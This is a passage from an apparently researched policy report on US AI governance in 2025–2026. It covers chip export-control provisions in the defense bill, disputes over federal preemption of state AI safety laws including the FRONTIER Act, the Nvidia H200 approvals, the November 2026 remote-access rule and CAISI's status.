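| Nvidia | Lobbied against the act with White House help | Its chief executive was under investigation |
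| Control of the next Congress | Not yet decided | Democrats due to take both chambers in January |

The 42–2 vote only partly explains the difference. It showed members of both parties that a chip bill could attract their colleagues, and the chair of one of the two main committees was already the bill's sponsor. Both were advantages in the final talks. But the House passed its defense bill six months after the vote without the chip provisions, and the GAIN AI Act had also passed a large public test before it was dropped.

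Support from congressional leaders was essential, but the reasons for it also need explaining. Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune publicly supported restrictions in November, a year after most Republicans had said little about them.

The scandal and the election are both plausible reasons for this change, and they came too close together to tell which one caused it. The first report on Huang appeared five days before the election, and he admitted the affair five days after it. The Business Times notes that Republicans had a reason to set their own terms before Democrats took over. The scandal also weakened the company that had fought hardest against these restrictions.

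If Republicans were mainly trying to settle AI policy before January, they would probably also have hurried the FRONTIER Act, which has not reached the House floor. That makes it somewhat more likely that the scandal mattered, but the bill may also have been delayed because its sponsors still disagreed about its text.

Scott's conduct also fits the scandal explanation. On 1 December he threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for withdrawing from a hearing on chip sales, according to International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. Two days later he approved the acts. But he may have been waiting for changes to the text, and his approval alone doesn't show which reason persuaded him.

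The White House's role is the clearest difference between the two years. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act and that officials had given technical advice on the MATCH Act. Administrations usually seek their last changes during the private talks, and a provision is much safer if the administration is negotiating over its wording than if it wants the provision removed.

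Changes in the text may have made this easier. A Blackwell ban matches Trump's stated policy, and the 18-month period leaves him some room later in his term. But the scandal or the election may have made the White House more willing to bargain, so its cooperation can't be treated as a fully separate cause. It's also unclear how much the text changed. Eastland's sources called the changes minimal, but outsiders can't check this until leaders publish the final version.

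It is unclear when the three acts were added to the Senate's draft. If they were added before 29 October, the scandal could explain why they stayed in but not why they were added. The Korea Times reported on 11 November that the Senate version "already" included all three, but that report is too late to show whether they were there before 29 October.

### The case for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls think computing power is China's biggest weakness in AI. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former Trump official, said that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He testified in June, before the scandal, so the case for the bills doesn't depend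 on it.

Opponents' strongest argument is still that the controls could give Huawei a protected home market. Feith replies that China came to dominate industries such as solar power and batteries without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip restrictions. His examples show that China would try to replace Nvidia anyway, but a ban could still help Huawei do it faster.

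How much a ban on Nvidia's chip sales to China would help Huawei depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or production capacity. Production seems to be the tighter limit at present. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a ban won't let it make more this year, although higher prices could pay for new factories later. Beijing has also told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, so Huawei already has some protection without help from Congress.

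Controls on chips alone could give Huawei a larger market while leaving it able to buy the machines it needs to supply that market. Feith thinks equipment may be the most important part of export policy for this reason. The MATCH Act is therefore more important than its low profile suggests, but it depends on pressuring allies. If Dutch and Japanese companies kept selling to China, American equipment makers would lose business with little effect on China.

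Smuggling complicates both sides' arguments. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips to China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all China's AI computing power. If tracking had stopped half of that, China would have about a sixth less. Opponents of tighter controls answer that smuggling shows controls can be evaded, which doesn't mean stricter ones would work. Tracking, if it works, is the part of the package that addresses this objection.

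The Commerce Department would have to enforce all three acts, and both parties say its export agency lacks experts. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that lawmakers also wanted to raise the agency's budget. Without more staff, Commerce could receive far more location data than it could investigate.

A law is also harder to correct than a licensing policy. Former Representative Todd Tiahrt wants Congress to keep provisions that might harm the AI chip industry out of the NDAA (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). An earlier defense bill partly supports his concern. In 1998 Congress used the NDAA to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes, because it feared that technology was reaching China. American satellite makers then lost market share, though how much of the loss the controls caused is disputed. Congress didn't loosen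 the rules until more than a decade later, in another defense bill, which shows that a rule can long outlast the conditions that led to it.

Khawam prefers congressional review to a fixed ban on the most advanced chips because review can adapt as technology changes. But a determined president can usually get a sale through review, so members who distrust this administration's handling of chip exports have good reason to want at least part of the limit written into law.

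### AI safety provisions in earlier defense bills

Congress has used defense bills to pass AI safety provisions before, mostly ones that direct the government rather than private developers. The NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which Congress enacted over Trump's veto, required NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks. The framework is voluntary for companies.

The bill that dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025 also contained some safety measures. According to WilmerHale, it gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to create a team to assess AI models and until June 2027 to finish a framework for those assessments. The framework must cover performance standards, testing, security and ethical use. The bill also required a cybersecurity framework for AI systems.

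A company that wanted a Pentagon contract might have to accept tests it would otherwise avoid, and might then use the same tests for its civilian products. But as with any purchasing rule, a developer could avoid the tests by not selling to the military. Congress would need a different provision to cover private development, and the negotiators would probably need the consent of House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce, as they needed Scott's on chips.

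## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

In late 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the defense bill while negotiators were deciding whether to keep the GAIN AI Act in it. They failed, as a similar attempt had in the Senate that July. Preemption of state laws is still what AI companies most want from Congress, so supporters of federal safety rules can offer to accept it in exchange for those rules.

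### Why companies want preemption

The number of state AI laws is growing, and only Congress or a court can override them. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. States therefore enacted about 12% of the bills, several times the rate in Congress.

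A frontier model is much the same product in every state, so a developer can't sensibly train or audit it differently for each one. In practice, the developer has to meet the strictest state's rules nationwide.

In a hypothetical example, a developer expects state safety laws to cost it $50 million a year and a federal audit law to cost $30 million. If the federal law replaces the state laws, the developer saves $20 million a year, so it has a reason to support a bill it would otherwise oppose. If the state laws stay in force, it still pays at least $50 million a year.

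For safety advocates, accepting preemption in exchange for a federal law is worthwhile only if that law would prevent more harm than the state laws it would block, including those not yet passed. They can refuse a bad offer because preemption needs 60 votes in the Senate unless it goes through reconciliation.

### Moratorium, ceiling and floor

A *moratorium* stops states from enforcing their AI laws for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. A *ceiling* replaces state rules with federal ones and bars states from requiring more. A *floor* displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal ones.

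Suppose State A requires each frontier developer to have two independent audits a year, and State B requires one every two years. The table shows how many audits a year the law in each state would require.

| Federal law | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.5 |
| Moratorium with no federal rule | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling with one federal audit a year | 1 | 1 |
| Floor with one federal audit a year | 2 | 1 |

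A developer that operates in both states already has two audits a year, and both examine the model that people in State B use. The ceiling would cut those audits to one, so people in State B would also lose an audit, even though the ceiling seems to help their state. The floor would change nothing for that developer unless State A later weakened its law, in which case the federal audit would still be required.

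### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium to the reconciliation bill that contained most of Trump's tax and spending plans. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, with some exceptions, without putting any federal safety duties in their place. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Her vote would have defeated the bill.

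Jay Obernolte has since called it a "messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee. MeriTalk's *Obernolte* reports that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. He said the backers wanted the federal government to act first and define which parts of AI regulation belonged to the states.

Reconciliation let Senate Republicans avoid a filibuster, but the *Byrd rule* limits what a reconciliation bill can include. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy, and overcoming a valid objection takes 60 votes. A ban on state AI laws that wasn't tied to federal spending or revenue would have been easy to challenge.

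Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to broadband money. In 2021 Congress had created a $42.45 billion program (BEAD) to help states extend internet access. Cruz's version added $500 million and required states to pause their AI laws for ten years if they wanted a share. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, let this approach go forward.

The change also appeared to weaken the moratorium. An equal share of $500 million would be $10 million per state, and a state that valued its AI laws more than that could refuse the money. Democrats, led by Maria Cantwell, argued that the wording also put the original BEAD money at risk. California's share of that money, about $1.9 billion, would be much harder to refuse.

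Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also objected, because her state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But a law would lose its exemption if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child safety advocates and others warned that companies could use this phrase to challenge nearly any law. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day and joined Cantwell's effort to remove the moratorium.

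The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in the early hours of 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

### What the 99 to 1 vote hides

Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the compromise had collapsed and the moratorium was going to lose, its supporters had little to gain from going on record against children's advocates, musicians and state officials. The 99 votes for removal therefore don't show how many senators opposed the moratorium, since the count would have been the same if 52 had opposed it and 47 had given up on it.

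If all 47 Democrats wanted to remove the moratorium, they needed only four Republican votes. The final count therefore doesn't show how many Republicans would have accepted the moratorium if Blackburn had stayed with the deal.

Some opponents wanted to protect particular state laws, some objected to Congress overriding states at all, and others wanted federal safeguards first. The vote is good evidence that the Senate wouldn't accept a moratorium with no federal rules attached, but poor evidence of how senators would vote on preemption combined with mandatory audits.

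### The second attempt and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again less than five months later. On 18 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they were considering adding a ban on state AI regulation to the defense bill. The same day, Trump called for action against "overregulation by the States", either through the defense bill or separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Public Citizen replied that Congress should set minimum national standards and leave stronger state laws in place.

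The defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, but it still needed Democratic votes in the Senate. After negotiators left the ban out in December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money left over after they have paid for their broadband networks.

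The order doesn't cancel any state law. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't make federal law alone. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution. States could also challenge the broadband condition in court, because Congress never made BEAD money depend on a state's AI laws.

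In a framework issued on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which the president couldn't provide himself. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership and warned against rules that weren't calibrated to risk. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. *Implied preemption* means that a court finds a conflict even though Congress wrote no preemption clause. The privacy group EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy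 statement mainly explains to companies and courts how the agency interprets the law. Judges can disagree with it, though a company sued by a state could cite it in its defense.

Pressure from the White House can influence states even if the administration's legal arguments are weak. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses complained.

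Utah is a clearer case. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it then died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes. The White House probably gave up almost nothing by sending the letter. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, signed a broad AI law the same year, although CCIA had asked for a veto.

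### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan then offered federal safety duties in exchange for preemption, which neither 2025 attempt had done. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists greater uniformity among the reasons the sponsors gave.

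The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI. But a document from Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, among the laws the draft would override. It also said frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

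The draft's safety rules then became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their duties grow with their revenue and AI spending. Each level in this table includes the duties above it.

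| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Large | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; have an independent audit of compliance every year; usually report every three months on risks from internal use |
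| Very large | Have a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) judge whether its safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |

Breaking most of these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could receive reports and sue, but the U.S. House bill would pause a state's case if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and settle for a small penalty.

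A model can pass an IVO's review despite posing a catastrophic risk, as long as its expected benefits outweigh that risk. If a model had expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 billion, so the model could pass. If an IVO found a developer's safeguards inadequate, it would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The bill doesn't require the developer to make the changes, but the Commerce Department's regulations could.

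A provisional emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Besides limiting the states, the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

### What the FRONTIER Act would stop states from doing

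The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the use of AI, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

| Proposal | What states would lose | For how long | Could State A still require two audits a year? |
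|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | 10 years | No |
| Cruz's Senate version, 2025 | The same, if they took the broadband money | 10 years | Only by refusing the money |
| June draft, 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obligations in the three areas | No end date | No |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the bill | Not yet published | Yes, if its law is more protective |

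The July bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft. California's training-data law would probably survive, because the summaries it requires don't concern catastrophic risk. Read literally, the bill would let a state require every developer to be able to shut down its models, since that isn't a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting rule. A company would surely challenge such a law, and a court might still find that it conflicted with the federal system.

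But the July bill's preemption is permanent. Under the June draft, states would have recovered their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the ban, so companies would have had to negotiate with Congress again to keep their protection. A permanent ban would let them keep it without negotiating, even if the federal duties turned out to be weak.

Some of the July bill's effects are easy to miss:

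- Preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, because its text sets no later date. Developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. State duties could therefore disappear months before the federal ones began.
- States couldn't require incident reports from any AI developer, including developers of smaller models to whom the federal duties don't apply. These companies might have to report to nobody.
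- The word "new" is ambiguous. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, but those states could argue that obligations already in force aren't new.

### Trahan's change to a floor

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a federal minimum ("floor preemption"), so more protective state laws would stand. As of early December, she had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not joined her. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without him.

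Courts would have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, a state might require two audits a year but let a developer hire an auditor in which it owns shares, while federal law requires one audit and forbids such ownership. A judge who compared the laws as a whole could reasonably favor either. If the judge compared them provision by provision, the developer would need two audits a year from auditors in which it owns no shares. Trahan's final text could settle this by specifying the method of comparison or by letting an agency decide.

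A floor also takes away most of what companies would gain from the bill. A developer that already has to comply with California and New York law would take on new federal duties and get little relief from state ones. Some companies might still accept a floor if they expected a federal law to make states less likely to pass their own. But many companies that might have supported the July bill would have good reason to oppose the new one.

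Trahan may be able to pass a bill in the House next year without those companies' support. She will need it more in the Senate, where the bill would need some Republican votes, and at the White House, which has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A compromise could be a ceiling that expires after a few years, or one that takes effect only after the federal audits have begun.

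### Who wants what

Preemption divides people who agree on much else about AI. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the June draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

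Safety groups liked parts of the draft but opposed the trade. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Brad Carson, speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. His group was already running ads in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan, and she later made roughly the change he wanted. The ads may have helped, though the Democrats' victory also gave her less reason to compromise with Republicans.

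In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize" the preemption clause in court to strike down laws the clause was never meant to cover. A narrow clause with clear exceptions would reduce this risk, but states would still have to pay to defend their laws in court.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a 1 December panel where speakers argued for three of these positions. Schruers wanted one consistent standard and said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. Butler wanted Congress to find the best protections in state law and match them. He argued that courts could resolve the remaining conflicts in the ordinary way if the federal law were strong enough. Fiefia wanted states to keep control of children's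 safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

Fiefia's division of labor between the states and the federal government is closer to the FRONTIER Act's than his criticism of federal preemption suggests. The July bill would leave most of the subjects he would give the states to them and make catastrophic risk a federal responsibility. It would also block the core of his Utah bill, which he plans to reintroduce. He objected most to the June draft's three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI", but the July bill's preemption is permanent and should worry him more.

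### One national rule or many

The strongest argument for a national rule is that a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would cross state lines, and so would the effects of a rule on how companies train it. If California's legislature decides how developers test their models, people in Ohio live with the result but can't vote those legislators in or out. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and CAISI, an office that tests frontier models, and few states have anything similar.

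Advocates of a single rule often argue instead that a patchwork of state laws is burdensome. Schruers cited laws that make services verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He added that differing requirements fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might leave certain states. These complaints are reasonable, but they mostly concern child safety and the use of AI, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states. The frontier safety laws it would override apply to only a few companies, most of them rich enough to comply with several similar laws.

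One advantage of state rules is that three large states have already passed safety laws for frontier models, while Congress never has. DLA Piper's analysts found that the June draft appeared to draw on those three laws, so federal drafters have already benefited from the states' experiments. If Congress gets a definition wrong, a state can correct it within a year or two, but under a permanent ceiling only Congress could.

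These arguments support different forms of preemption for different subjects. A floor is easier to justify for rules such as the required number of audits, because a developer can satisfy two states' different requirements by doing more. A ceiling is easier to justify where states might require contradictory changes to the same model. Reporting forms and deadlines are also good candidates for a single national rule, because fifty slightly different incident reports would add work without making anyone safer. The FRONTIER Act's three areas consist mostly of duties that a developer can satisfy across states by doing more, so by this test Trahan's floor fits them better than the July ceiling did.

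### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster.

The federal government collects roughly 17% of national output in taxes. At that rate, $561 billion in revenue requires about $3.3 trillion in additional output (561 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 3,300), a little under 1% of likely US output over the decade. The estimate therefore depends on the claim that state AI laws would otherwise reduce total output by nearly 1%.

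That is possible if AI greatly raises productivity and state laws seriously delay its use. But CCIA assumed the size of both effects, and its estimate changes in proportion to them. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as Wagener assumes, most of the estimate would fall by half. Some laws might speed up adoption, for example if independent testing made hospitals trust an AI system more.

The $600 billion is also a gain to the federal budget and leaves out whatever harm the state laws would have prevented. A law that cost the Treasury $1 billion in tax revenue could still be worth having if it prevented $5 billion of fraud.

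The estimate is least useful for judging the FRONTIER Act. The estimated savings come from businesses across the economy adopting AI sooner, and California's requirement that OpenAI publish a safety plan doesn't slow adoption by a hospital or a bank. The state rules most likely to slow adoption are those on how businesses use AI, and the FRONTIER Act would leave those in force.

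## Agencies and the White House

A president can't cancel state AI laws by executive order, but he and his agencies have far more freedom where Congress has already given them power. Export control is the main example in AI policy. Without a vote in Congress, the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and in November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of such chips in other countries.

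### Formal routes

| Route | What an outsider can do | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Answer an agency's questions before it drafts anything | The answers |
| Proposed rule | Comment on the text | The comments, and the agency's reply to the main points |
| White House review of a rule | Ask the reviewers for a meeting | Who attended, and on which rule |
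| Advisory body | Serve on it or send it evidence | Its meetings and reports |
| Agency budget | Ask the White House or Congress for money or instructions | The president's request and the spending bill |

An agency that ignores a serious objection to a proposed rule may lose in court, so a detailed comment can matter even if officials dislike it. But the export control statute exempts export rules from the usual duty to take comments first and from the ordinary law on court review. The Commerce Department often issues them as *interim final rules*, which can take effect before the department has considered any comments.

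The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews most of the important rules before agencies issue them, normally for up to 90 days. A safety group can ask for a meeting during the review, and so can a company that hopes the White House will overrule the agency.

Advisory bodies matter partly because of who sits on them. Trump has asked his science and technology council for a report on AI's risks. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier this year, now serves on a presidential technology council, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

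The budget is easy to overlook as a way to shape AI policy because the sums for AI are so small. For fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular spending. CAISI gets $10 million a year, so Congress could double its budget by shifting to it about one dollar in 8,000 of that total. These statements also include instructions on how agencies should use their money, which agencies usually follow even though they aren't law.

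### One rule from comment to decision

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and took comments afterward. A chip needed a license if its processing performance was above a threshold and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the processing performance of its restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

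A year later the department revised the rules, building on the comments, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that need a license | Powerful chips with fast connections | Powerful chips whatever their connections, and some weaker chips with high performance density |
| Chips just below the threshold | No license | Some require advance notice to the department |
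| Destinations | Mainly China | 43 countries, to catch resale |
| Relief for industry | Narrower | New temporary licenses for some work done for companies from the United States and allied countries; easier approval for some products with foreign competitors |

*Performance density* is a chip's processing performance divided by its area. Without this measure, a company could replace one restricted chip with several small ones that together did the same work.

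The comments probably didn't cause the main change. The A800 obviously got around the 2022 rules, so the department had reason to close that gap even without them. The comments more plausibly led to the temporary licenses, because companies knew better than officials which ordinary business the rules had accidentally disrupted.

A change of president can make public comments on a rule irrelevant. The Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 May (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule.

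### Informal routes

Companies can also go to the president or his advisers directly. Lobbying reports show little of this contact. Infobae notes that OpenAI's report for the third quarter of 2026 lists contacts with the White House and the Commerce and State departments, among others.

Appointments can give an industry influence before it lobbies anyone. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI at the start of his second term, had backgrounds in technology investing, not in testing AI models. Their views on regulation, even if sincere, may have made the White House more receptive to investors' arguments.

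Gifts and praise are cheaper ways to build goodwill. A donation for a White House building project isn't subject to the $3,500 limit on a contribution to a candidate, because the money doesn't go to a campaign. In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Washington that Trump was an advantage for the United States that no other country could have, and Trump has since called Huang a genius.

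The White House also influences companies. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over his affair, and five days later Nvidia's board said it didn't intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that by 23 November the board had reversed its position, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

### The H200 decision

The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, which the administration had blocked and then allowed earlier in 2025. Huang lobbied for months to sell the H200 in China and met Trump in early December. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match, and began considering applications for such exports case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

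The public learned who the customers were almost a year later, when The New York Times reported on 7 November 2026 that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. On 19 November Representative Brian Mast released licensing records. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of them, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies, but the summary doesn't establish that they were listed before the approvals.

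None of the chips approved for sale to Chinese companies had shipped by May. Nvidia said in November that it had since halted H200 shipments to China, but it is unclear whether any shipped in between.

Much of the argument about the case mixes these facts with guesses about motive.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Huang lobbied for months and met Trump shortly before the decision | Press reports |
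| Nvidia gave $25 million toward the White House ballroom, months before the decision | The gift is reported; Representative Gregory Meeks supplied the timing |
| The government would get a quarter of the revenue | The announced terms |
| The gift or the friendship caused the approval | Inference from timing |
| The approved chips strengthened China's military | Some buyers had military ties, but no approved chip had shipped by May |

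The gift that The Business Times describes would have been a good bet for Nvidia if it had any effect. If all 880,000 chips were Nvidia's and sold for $25,000 each, sales would total $22 billion, of which Nvidia would keep $16.5 billion. Raising the chance of approval by one percentage point would then be worth $165 million in expected revenue. This explains why a company might give, but it is not evidence that the gift changed Trump's decision.

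Trump had other reasons to approve the sales. The Treasury's share of the revenue in the example would be $5.5 billion, and Sacks and others argued that selling to China would keep its companies dependent on American technology. The administration was also loosening export controls as part of its trade talks with Beijing. One rule had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and the Commerce Department suspended it for a year about six weeks later, following those talks, according to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. Nvidia's gift isn't needed to explain that suspension, so it may not be needed to explain the H200 decision either.

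The department's handling of Megaspeed raises a separate question about access. Commerce agents had investigated the Singapore company for months over suspected smuggling when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the Times reported. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A transfer to prosecutors can mean a case has become more serious, so the sequence alone doesn't prove that the lawyers stopped the investigation. The department finally restricted exports to Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, after the scandal.

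### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. A 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule didn't expressly cover renting out computing power, so companies concluded that renting was legal.

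The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.

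The limit applies to one data center or to several that share work. A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s in each of two separate data centers would use about 8 million units in each and stay under the limit. If the operator linked the two sites, the total of 16 million would require a license. The rule is therefore stricter for training a large model, which needs many chips working together, than for smaller jobs that a company can split among unconnected sites.

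Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the department will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

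The administration took no comments before issuing the rule, which tightened controls, or before making the H200 decision, which loosened them. The rule came out four days after Huang resigned, which suggests that the scandal contributed to its release. Officials must have started on the 132-page document well before then, so the scandal more plausibly ended a dispute over whether to issue the rule than prompted them to write it.

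The departments had clearly been in dispute. Commerce took the unusual step of announcing that its own rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign of the split within the government. The Business Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led criticism of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's enforcement. A company with support in one department may therefore still lose if the president backs another.

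The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its export regulations, and had supported a bill to let it regulate this. The department now claims that the 2023 rule covered rentals all along, so companies that relied on the old advice could face trouble over past business. The chip provisions that leaders have agreed to put in the defense bill would give at least some of these limits a firmer legal basis.

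Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). They go to the Commerce Department, which says it did not write the rule.

### CAISI's uncertain position

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and competitiveness.

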